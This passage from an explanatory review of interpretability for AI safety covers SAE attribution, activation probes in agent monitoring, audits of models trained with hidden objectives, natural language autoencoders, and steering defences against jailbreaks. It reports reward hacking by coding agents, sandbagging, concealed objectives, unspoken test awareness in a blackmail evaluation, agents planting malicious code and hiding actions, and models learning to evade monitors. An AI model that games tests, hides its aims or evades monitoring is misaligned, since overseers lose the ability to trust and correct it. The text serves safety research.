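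Ideally, they would set one latent's direction back to its average level, see how much less likely the answer became, and repeat this for each of about 2 million latents. That would take far too much computation, so they estimate the effect with calculus. For a latent with direction d, the attribution at one token of the prompt is

δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation vector at that token and ā is the average activation over many prompts, so the second factor measures how much more of the direction is present than usual. The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability, and its gradient g is the rate at which the loss changes with each component of a. The first factor therefore measures how sensitive the answer's probability is to the direction. The same g is used for all the latents, so it only has to be computed once.

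Three invented latents show how this differs from a ranking by activity.

| Latent | Amount above average | Change in loss per unit (g·d) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| B | 2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Latent A is the most active but hardly affects the answer. Setting B back to its average would raise the loss by about 0.4, making the answer a third less likely. Steering with C would have a large effect, but C was at its usual level, so it did not contribute to this answer. The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly between the latent's current level and its average, so it can be badly wrong when the effect levels off.

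Much of what makes an answer likely has nothing to do with whether it is harmful. To remove these unrelated factors, Dupre la Tour and Mossing sampled a good and a bad answer to the same prompt, subtracted one answer's attribution from the other's, and averaged the differences over many prompts. They used 35 pairs from a model trained to give wrong health information and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed a user's beliefs.

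They then steered with the 100 latents that had the largest attribution differences. In both cases, more of these latents could increase or decrease the bad behaviour than of the 100 whose activity changed most, and their average effect was larger. The method also needs only one model, whereas the earlier one needed versions from before and after the training. It still requires examples of the bad behaviour, so it can help explain only problems that are already known.

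The latent that the researchers call the "provocative" feature increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement of users' beliefs by 40%. They hadn't expected the same latent to have the largest effect on both, out of all those they tried. It fires on heated political argument, and steering with it produces aggressive, extreme language.

If this latent were used to monitor a model, it couldn't show which of the two problems the model had, and it would presumably raise a false alarm whenever someone pasted in an angry newspaper column.

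### The same search in open models

Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme were running a similar search when OpenAI published its results. They stopped work and released their findings so far as *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025). They had fine-tuned two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on bad medical advice. For each, they subtracted the original model's average activation at the last token before the reply from the misaligned model's. They then looked for the SAE latents whose directions were most similar to this difference.

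From the top 200 of 131,072 latents in each model, the researchers picked ten that seemed relevant. One in Llama activates on jailbreaks that ask the model to play an evil character, and Qwen has latents for sarcasm and for fictional villains. The match with OpenAI's findings is striking because the models, the SAEs and the way of ranking latents were all different. Setting the ten latents to zero at a single layer considerably reduced but did not eliminate misaligned answers, and the models stayed coherent.

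No single latent accounts for much of what the training changed. The highest cosine similarity between a chosen latent and the overall difference was 0.141, which corresponds to about 2% of the difference's squared length.

The ten latents in Llama became more active in the misaligned model, but they also became more active in a comparison model trained on good data, by more than the researchers had expected. The clean separation OpenAI found between good and bad models may therefore not hold for every model. Any fine-tuning seems to change the activity of these latents somewhat, so an operator would have to know how much change is normal.

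### Probes as the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring

All of this research compares finished models in a laboratory. An AI agent that runs commands, edits files and uses the internet can do damage within minutes, so its developer also wants to know what it is doing as it works.

In March 2026, OpenAI used another language model to monitor its internal coding agents. The model reviewed an agent's actions and written reasoning only after the session had ended, and it passed suspicious cases to people, as Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*.

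By the end of October, the order had changed, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) listed activation probes as "layer 0", ahead of a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. The aim is for people to step in before an incident gets worse. According to *Rogue AI agents*, an essay by an interpretability researcher, the probes read the model's activations at every token it generates and escalate worrying signals.

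The arrangement is a cascade, like Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. It probably saves more compute here, because an agent may produce text for hours, nearly all of it harmless. The probe can also check the text before the session ends.

### Less reasoning to read

The other reason to look inside the model is that its text has become less informative. Current models usually write out their reasoning before they act. This "chain of thought" has been the most useful evidence for a monitor, but it was never complete. *Rogue AI agents* cites experiments in which models used information without mentioning it in their reasoning, and others in which the reasoning was illegible.

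*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's most capable models, as saying that OpenAI takes the decrease in the model's monitorability very seriously. The documentation describes the model's own alignment as the main safeguard and monitoring as an additional layer of protection.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also found that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning as a source of evidence.

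Some evidence suggests that activations contain information the written reasoning leaves out. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) compared ways of predicting from a model's reasoning whether its final answer would be unsafe. A linear probe on the activations did significantly better than people, strong language models and text classifiers that read the reasoning. It could often predict the outcome before the model had finished thinking. But these models wrote out their reasoning, and the probe used the activations at those words. A probe for a model that reasons silently has less information to use, and its training examples are harder to label.

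Probes also get worse as the task gets harder. *Rogue AI agents* describes research by the same British institute on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Probes did well at first, while a language model reading the text did worse as the problems got harder. The probes also deteriorated in later experiments with larger models and harder tasks.

Text-based monitoring can still be useful. In one of the institute's tests, ordinary security monitoring caught an agent that had tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project, invented people to influence the project's maintainer and then tried to hide what it had done.

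### Catching a coding agent that cheats

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well activations reveal reward hacking, where a coding agent passes its tests by deleting the one that fails or hard-coding the expected output instead of fixing the program. Wilhelm and colleagues had earlier tried to detect reward hacking with SAE latents, while Jiang and colleagues used probes on the raw activations.

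The dataset contains 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. An attempt is labeled as cheating if the agent tried to cheat, even if it didn't succeed. For example, an agent may delete one test and then fail another. If that attempt were labeled harmless, the probe would learn to ignore such cheating.

One of their probes scores each token from the activations at two layers and averages the eight highest scores. It is a variation on the MultiMax probe that Google DeepMind built for Gemini. The full monitor adds other probes and some simple checks of the finished files. It had an AUROC of 0.997 at distinguishing cheating from honest attempts at the same problem, and took 8 milliseconds. It was faster and more accurate than probing the agent after asking it whether it had been truthful.

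However, the files themselves contain strong clues. Where the agent could edit the tests, 98% of the cheating attempts had changed them, so the activations may not account for much of the 0.997. Their clearer advantage is speed, because a probe can flag cheating while the agent is still writing.

The agent also cheated far more than it normally would, because it was instructed to pass by any means necessary. With neutral instructions, it took shortcuts in 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of honest attempts would flag more honest attempts than dishonest ones, even if it caught every shortcut.

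Jiang and colleagues then used the monitor's score as a penalty during reinforcement learning. With the penalty, 1 to 5% of passing solutions relied on cheating, compared with 82 to 91% without it, and the monitor stayed accurate as the agent changed. However, other researchers have found that such training can teach a model to evade its monitor instead of behaving better, so a developer that trains against its probes could lose the use of them. OpenAI separately discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to hide misbehavior.

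A company that rents an agent from OpenAI or Anthropic can't add its own probes, because it never receives the activations. It can check what the agent writes and does, but has to trust the developer for the rest. With an open model, the company can build its own probes. *Rogue AI agents* did this for two open models as part of *Beyond the Black Box*, and the probes predicted how risky an agent's next tool call would be with about 90% accuracy. The essay doesn't settle how well a monitor could have done from the text alone.

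## Anthropic's audits of models with hidden problems

When OpenAI's researchers searched for the "toxic persona" latent, they already knew how their models misbehaved. An auditor examining a new model usually doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. Auditing should suit SAEs better than catching misuse does, because SAEs, unlike probes, don't need labelled examples. Anthropic tested this by training models to have hidden problems and letting auditors look for them.

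### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Sam Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25*, an issue of a monthly research review, describes the contest.

The objective involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training to teach it to produce answers that score well. Anthropic wanted the model to do whatever it believed reward models prefer, even when it knew that users did not. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and to hide its objective. The model also acted on the other five, which appeared only in the documents, so it seems to have learned a general aim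 rather than 47 separate habits.

The two teams that could use SAEs quickly found latents related to reward-model bias and worked out the objective from them. A third team had no SAEs but could read the training data and write the beginning of the model's answers. It made the model continue a "hidden scratchpad" that opened with a plan for what not to mention, and the continuation revealed the objective. The fourth team had only ordinary customer access and did not find the objective.

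Four teams are too few to separate the value of a tool from the skill of the people using it, and the third team's success shows that SAEs weren't necessary. The researchers then compared eight techniques, this time knowing what the hidden problem was. Analysing the training data and examining SAE latents worked best, though keyword searches of the data helped only someone who knew which words to look for.

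### Searching the training data by meaning

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) replaced them with AI agents, which can start fresh any number of times. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first hypothesis. Running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

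Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by meaning rather than exact wording, were key to winning. The two may have done much the same thing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, including the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text that left those documents out. The SAE may therefore have been a complicated way to search for incriminating documents, which an auditor who has the data can do directly.

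A replication is slightly more favourable to SAEs. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.3 70B to have the same objective and to resist questioning about it. Making the model write the user's next message, or continue a third-person description of its own odd behaviour, had sometimes exposed the original model but did not expose this one. But one latent in a public SAE trained on ordinary chats fired wherever the model acted on a bias, whether it was recommending a film or adding pointless decimals to a number. However, the researchers knew what they were looking for, and in Llama before this training the latent responds mostly to chemistry and technology. They are unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

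In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have each of 14 hidden behaviours in four ways, which made 56 models. The behaviours included constant flattery and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. All the models were also trained not to confess. An AI investigator built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

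With ordinary chat alone, the investigator guessed correctly in 35.5% of runs. SAEs helped little on any type of model. With the best tool, a second model wrote many varied openings, the audited model continued them as plain text outside the chat format, and the investigator read the results. This tool, which didn't use activations, raised the success rate to 58%.

SAEs made a large difference in one case, a set of models that were sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. For one version, the investigator found this in one run out of 16 with chat alone, and in eight with SAE latents about AI governance. With the best tools that didn't use activations, it found this in 15. In another case, latents about the input format of programming contests were a clue that a model faked its solutions to coding problems, but the investigator asked general questions about coding and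 missed it. A more capable investigator might get more out of the same latents.

### Turning activations into text

An SAE can describe an activation only with a fixed list of latents that someone then has to interpret. Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes an activation in ordinary sentences instead. It consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. Training goes as follows:

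1. The researchers run the original model on ordinary text and save the activation h at one token, from a middle or later layer.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a prompt asking it to describe a vector. The researchers insert h into this prompt in place of one token's starting vector. The verbaliser then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that h came from. It takes z as input and produces a vector ĥ.
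4. The squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖² measures how much the description failed to convey. The reconstructor learns to reduce this error directly. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with smaller errors more likely.

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, a description from the verbaliser with an error of 0.1 accounts for 80% of the variation and one with an error of 0.3 accounts for 40%, so training favours the first. The finished NLAs accounted for 60 to 80% of the variation.

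The error doesn't depend on whether people can understand the description, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. In early experiments, some runs drifted into garbled text while the reconstructions improved. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries of texts that Claude Opus 4.5 had written, which kept the later descriptions readable. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning.

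### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such conversations, the eventual language appeared in the NLA's descriptions long before the model wrote in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In one of them, the user had mentioned vodka, but "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne.

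This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they searched the data and found such examples. Researchers had found faults in datasets with SAE latents before, as in Google DeepMind's jailbreak test, but this fault had affected a commercial model in development.

In another test, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the NLA's descriptions, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. The researchers checked the timing with SAE features, which also showed the model computing the answer before the call. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported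 the result, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture information that affects behaviour. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then took the description of one token's activation, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor convert both versions back into vectors. Adding the difference between the vectors to the model's activations at that token made odd answers much more common. But the original behaviour was fragile, and they couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

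### Unspoken signs that a model recognises a test

Safety tests lose much of their value if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning did not express any suspicion that it was being tested. However, the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

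To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's transcripts and had another model check the descriptions for signs of test awareness. They counted any transcript with at least one sign. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted, and on seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in writing. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also counted, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. If the true rate in ordinary sessions were 10%, a sample of only 50 would still contain two or fewer such sessions about one time in nine, so an evaluation just above 5% may not differ from normal use.

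Changing the conditions gave stronger evidence. Steering the model towards test awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations the researchers tried, and steering away from it lowered the measure. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the measure fell or stayed the same on all of them, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found awareness in fewer transcripts than the model's written reasoning showed, because a sample of 50 tokens from an answer of several thousand can easily miss the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend the measure only for comparing evaluations, and they note that a linear probe might detect the same thing.

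### Replaying the auditing game

The researchers then compared NLAs with other tools on the 2025 auditing game, using an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The documents describing the 52 biases had attributed them to a nonexistent University of Oxford study. This time, the researchers kept those documents out of the training text for both the SAE and the NLA. The agent won if it established that the model knew its odd habits exploited documented biases of reward models.

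Agents with an NLA could win without any of the model's training data, which agents with earlier tools could not reliably do. A typical agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the answer and found a description that mentioned known reward-model biases. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help agents with or without the data, because they had latents for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them.

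Semantic search still worked well when agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which included the invented documents. They often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost at once, and NLAs added nothing in this setting. Agents that could search the data from every stage did worse because they expected the cause to lie in the later stages and mostly looked there.

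The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because both of its halves started as copies of the model with the hidden objective, so their weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the training brought this knowledge out. The advantage is realistic, since a developer could do the same with its own model, but it makes it harder to tell whether the verbaliser was describing an activation or using what it already knew. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they had decided the old rules undervalued.

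### False statements and cost

NLA descriptions contain many false statements, and the share of false statements didn't fall during training. On a text about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. The researchers therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and confirm important conclusions by other means. However, they could measure accuracy only for claims about the text. Auditors care most about claims about what the model was "thinking", and nobody has correct answers to check those against.

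A model may also be unable to put some information into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The model might be unable to describe the trigger even though other interpretability methods can detect it.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript means generating 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider longer transcripts impractical. An NLA can therefore help investigate a suspicious passage, but it can't screen a model's traffic as a probe can.

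### Probes for deception

Once auditors have identified a kind of misbehaviour, a developer can collect examples and train a probe to catch it. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, took this approach in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). *Monitoring concepts*, an overview of research in this area, lists the paper among efforts to build monitors that need little compute and flag hidden misalignment in models already in use. Apollo also found that SAE probes rarely beat simpler ones.

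Even a reliable deception probe would not be enough for an audit. In the auditing game, it might have revealed that the model was concealing something, but not that the secret concerned reward models.

The UK AI Security Institute studied sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in its own auditing game, where SAEs and probes were useful but easily confounded. According to *AuditBench*, auditors who could only question the sandbagging models failed to identify them, so access to activations can still matter when questioning isn't enough.

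### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

For years, the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into interpretable components and working out how these interact. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) drew on Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

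Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations, partly because of the decline of visible reasoning, which OpenAI has also reported. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators then have to establish why the model acted as it did and explain it in terms the public can understand. The team has recently put considerable effort into such investigations, including one into Claude's conduct during the UK institute's cybersecurity test.

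Alongside this work, the team does basic research on how models think and generalise. Lindsey writes that Anthropic also needs interpretability to anticipate how its training will shape the alignment of future models.

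## Blocking jailbreaks by changing a model's features

A steering defence changes a model's activations to make the model itself refuse. The probes that Anthropic and Google use against misuse only read the activations, so another part of the system has to stop the answer. To steer the model, a developer looks for SAE latents that make it refuse, or latents that a jailbreak suppresses, and changes their values while the model runs. The weights stay the same, so the developer can adjust the defence or switch it off without retraining.

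### Choosing the strength

The basic operation adds a direction to the activation:

x' = x + a·d

Here x is the activation vector, d is the latent's decoder direction and a is the strength. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the model refuses whenever the first is above 4. The second holds information for an unrelated maths problem, which the model gets wrong if steering moves this number by more than 4. The latent's direction is (0.8, 0.6), so it mostly represents refusal but overlaps with the maths.

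| Strength | Harmful request | Maths problem | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (−3, 1) | Complies with the request, solves the problem |
| 2 | (2.6, 1.2) | (−1.4, 2.2) | Complies with the request, solves the problem |
| 5 | (5, 3) | (1, 4) | Refuses the request, solves the problem |
| 7 | (6.6, 4.2) | (2.6, 5.2) | Refuses the request, gets the problem wrong |
| 10 | (9, 6) | (5, 7) | Refuses both |

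Only a strength of about 5 works. Too much steering first makes the model worse at maths and then makes it refuse harmless questions.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, measured how the strength of a change affects a real model, Google's Gemma 2B. They changed a latent for evolution and natural selection and tested the model on a biology question it normally answered correctly. Setting the latent to zero had no effect, and setting it to −5 had very little. At about −20, the model chose a wrong answer with more than 99% probability. Its accuracy on unrelated questions didn't drop until the value fell below −30.

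### A refusal latent in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to strengthen refusals in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already been through extensive safety training. They asked it for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, which it refused to write, and found fewer than 100 latents that fired on at least two tokens of the refusal. They then amplified candidate latents from this group and checked the effect on 250 other prompts. One latent increased refusals more consistently than the rest.

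They then fixed this latent at 10 or 12 on every token. Fixing it at 10 adds (10 − f)·d to the activation, where f is the value the latent would otherwise have had. For comparison, they tested a system prompt, a standing instruction that told the model to consider safety before answering. The table gives percentages. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

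| | No defence | System prompt | Latent at 10 | Latent at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 29.4 | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| MMLU score | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| GSM8K score | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

Steering made the model much more resistant to single-prompt attacks and somewhat more resistant to attacks spread over a conversation. But the steered model also refused two-thirds of safe prompts, which is too many for practical use. The system prompt stopped more of the multi-turn attacks than steering did and barely lowered exam scores.

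The fall in exam scores is the more surprising result. O'Brien and colleagues found no case where the steered model refused an exam question. It got more of them wrong, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a score of 36% means the model had lost most of its usable knowledge.

To check whether refusal was the problem, the researchers raised a latent for Western philosophy instead of the refusal latent. This could lower the scores even more, and in one answer the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from this kind of steering rather than from a conflict between safety and ability. In Llama 3.1 8B, raising a refusal latent also increased refusals of unsafe prompts, from 60% to 80%, and lowered the MMLU score from 68% to 59%.

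O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier finds a prompt suspicious. This would spare most harmless users, but the defence would miss any jailbreak the classifier misses.

### Finding what a jailbreak suppresses

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, chose their latents much more carefully. Their method, CC-Delta, compares the same harmful request with and without the jailbreak text around it. Models usually refuse the plain request, so the comparison should reveal what the jailbreak changes. It works as follows:

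1. Run the model on the plain request and on the jailbreak prompt, which contains the request word for word. Keep only the activations at the request's own tokens, so that the jailbreak's wording doesn't enter the comparison directly.
2. For each latent, take its average over those tokens in the plain version and subtract its average in the jailbreak version. Do this for all 2,020 pairs of prompts.
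3. Discard latents that differ in more than 95% of the pairs, because they probably reflect the format of the jailbreaks.
4. Keep the latents whose differences lean consistently in one direction.
5. Rank these by their median difference divided by its standard deviation, and select the top n.

The fourth step uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Suppose a latent's differences over four pairs are 5, 3, 2 and −1. The test ranks them by size, ignoring sign, which gives 4, 3, 2 and 1. The ranks of the positive differences add up to 9, and the negative difference has rank 1. If the jailbreak had no consistent effect, the positive and negative totals would tend to be similar. Four pairs are too few to rule out chance, but the test can detect even a modest shift with 2,020 pairs.

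The largest SAEs in the study had about 131,000 latents, so testing each at the usual 5% level would select roughly 6,500 by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which sets a stricter threshold so that no more than about 5% of the selected latents should be false positives.

While the model runs, CC-Delta shifts every selected latent by its average difference Δᵢ, multiplied by a strength α:

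x' = x + α(Δ₁d₁ + Δ₂d₂ + …)

If a latent averages 6 in plain requests and 2 in jailbreaks, Δ is 4, and a strength of 1 restores its usual level. Everything in the brackets is fixed in advance, so the developer can add it up once to get a single vector and never run the SAE again. Running the SAE on each token would take 13 to 29 times as long as adding this vector. CC-Delta is therefore ordinary steering with a vector that the SAE helps choose. It adds the vector whether or not the prompt is a jailbreak, so it affects harmless prompts too.

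### Results on four models

Assogba and colleagues learned the vector from five kinds of jailbreak and tested it on twelve, seven of which were new. They separately tested a thirteenth attack, which adapts to the model's replies. Their safety score is 100 when no answer is harmful. They measured usefulness by the model's scores on MMLU and on a test of following instructions, and by the fluency of its writing.

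The table compares CC-Delta with three other defenses: a reminder to behave responsibly, dense steering, and OpenAI's moderation filter applied to the prompts. Dense steering adds the average difference between raw activations on plain requests and on jailbreaks. For CC-Delta and dense steering, the table gives the best safety score achieved without lowering any of the three usefulness scores by more than 10 points.

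| Model | No defence | Reminder | Dense steering | CC-Delta | Moderation filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 60.1 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 63.8 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 64.1 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta beat dense steering on every model, though by only 0.4 points on Gemma 2 9B. This is one of the few controlled comparisons in which SAE latents outperform raw activations. On Llama, however, the reminder worked better than CC-Delta and didn't make the model less useful. The filter scored highest throughout, but the researchers assumed that it doesn't reduce usefulness. This inflates its score, because a filter also blocks some harmless prompts.

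Stronger steering raised CC-Delta's safety score to about 99 on all four models, but at that strength their fluency had fallen from nearly 100 to between 0 and 20.

CC-Delta largely avoids the loss of knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues saw. At the settings in the table, MMLU fell by at most 2.6 points, and even at the highest safety scores it fell by no more than 5 points on three of the models. The main side effect is now worse instruction following, where scores dropped by 7 to 9 points. This would be a serious drawback for an AI agent. The two studies used different models and SAEs, so better selection may not explain the whole improvement.

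Tests on Llama suggest that how latents are selected matters. Comparing whole prompts instead of matching tokens made the results worse, as did ranking latents by average difference without the statistical filter. Matching tokens didn't help dense steering at all. The SAE seems to make it possible to pick out a few relevant changes, which the raw difference mixes with everything else.

The selected latents are still hard to understand. Among the top 25 on Llama, the highest-ranked responds to legal limits on free speech, but others have labels about musicians or health drinks. All 25 were less active on the jailbreak version of a request than on the plain version, which suggests that jailbreaks work partly by suppressing these features. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports a similar problem with another selection method, where only four of the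 ten most influential latents fired on text related to safety. A person checking either defence by reading its latents would struggle to tell which ones were useful and which were selected by accident.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

The thirteenth attack was much harder to stop. It lowered the undefended models' safety scores to between 17 and 22. CC-Delta raised them to between 25 and 36 when it was allowed to reduce usefulness by at most 10 points, while the moderation filter, applied to the models' answers, raised them to between 36 and 43. When CC-Delta was allowed to reduce usefulness by up to 25 points, scores rose to between 63 and 68 on three models, but only to 34 on Gemma 2 9B.

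This attack reacts to a model's replies but wasn't designed to defeat CC-Delta. Assogba and colleagues don't report testing the defence against an attacker who knows how it works and searches for prompts that succeed despite the added vector. The defence also can't protect a model whose weights are public, since anyone running the model can leave the vector out.

Newer papers test steering against attackers who adapt to it. *BarrierSteer* (2026) optimised attacks against the model with its steering defence switched on. These attacks partly bypassed the defence, even where fixed attacks had almost never succeeded. *CounterSteer* (2026) uses steering to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads. The attacker rewrote each injection after seeing how the defended agent responded, but over six rounds the success rate rose only from 14.7%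 to 17.5%. Steering can therefore resist an adaptive attacker, at least on this task, but CC-Delta has yet to pass such a test.

### Circuit breakers

A developer can also change how a model represents harmful answers by retraining it, without an SAE. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained a small set of additional weights with two goals. On harmful answers, the new activations h' should be at right angles to the original activations h, so that the layers that follow can't use them to continue the answer. On harmless text, they should stay the same. The two losses are

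harmful: max(0, cos(h, h'))

harmless: ‖h − h'‖

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first loss reaches zero once no component along the original direction remains. Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and ends with equal weight on both.

The method trains on harmful answers rather than on jailbreaks. Attackers can phrase a request in many ways, but every successful attack leads to a harmful answer, so the developer doesn't have to anticipate each new attack. Across tests with and without attacks, the average rate of harmful compliance fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% on Llama 3 8B. Scores on general benchmarks fell by at most half a point.

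Assogba and colleagues got much worse results when they trained circuit breakers for their own comparison, with fluency close to zero on three of the four models. But they measured fluency on answers to harmful requests, which circuit breakers aim to disrupt, so this is weak evidence about ordinary use. On the more informative test of following instructions, Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 81 to 35, while Llama's didn't fall. On Llama, circuit breakers were as safe as CC-Delta at the 10-point limit, with a safety score of 74.3, and didn't lower its score on any of the three usefulness tests.

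In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) later broke the circuit-breaker models in every case by directly altering the vectors that represent the input tokens. Zou and colleagues had reported success rates of 10 to 16% for this type of attack. An ordinary customer couldn't carry out the attack because it requires access to the model's internals, but the result suggests that the original evaluation was too optimistic.

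### Reducing toxicity and removing knowledge

Developers could also build the latent they need instead of searching for one. *SCAR* (Härle, Friedrich and colleagues, 2024) trained an SAE on Llama 3 8B with an additional loss that forces one chosen latent to match toxicity labels, in effect putting a probe inside the SAE. Turning the latent down made the model's text about 15% less toxic on average, and up to 30% for very toxic prompts, with almost no change in benchmark scores. Steering with an SAE trained without the labels produced nonsense. However, the paper measured how the model continued toxic text, which is a different problem from stopping jailbreaks.

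Farrell and colleagues went further and tried to remove dangerous knowledge. They set 10 to 50 biology latents in Gemma 2 2B to negative values whenever they fired, then tested the model on questions about bioweapons and related biology that it had reliably answered correctly before. They compared this with RMU, a fine-tuning method from which circuit breakers later developed. Both methods could lower the score by similar amounts, but the SAE method did more damage to the model's answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, and less to its predictions of ordinary text. The SAE method also leaves the knowledge in the weights and hides it only while the steering is on.

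In another experiment, Farrell and colleagues kept the biology latents as triggers but pushed random latents. On Gemma 2 2B, this removed much less knowledge than pushing the biology latents. On the older Gemma 2B, it worked just as well. In that older model, the SAE apparently served to detect biology questions, and almost any large disturbance could then spoil the answer.

### Detecting a behaviour and controlling it

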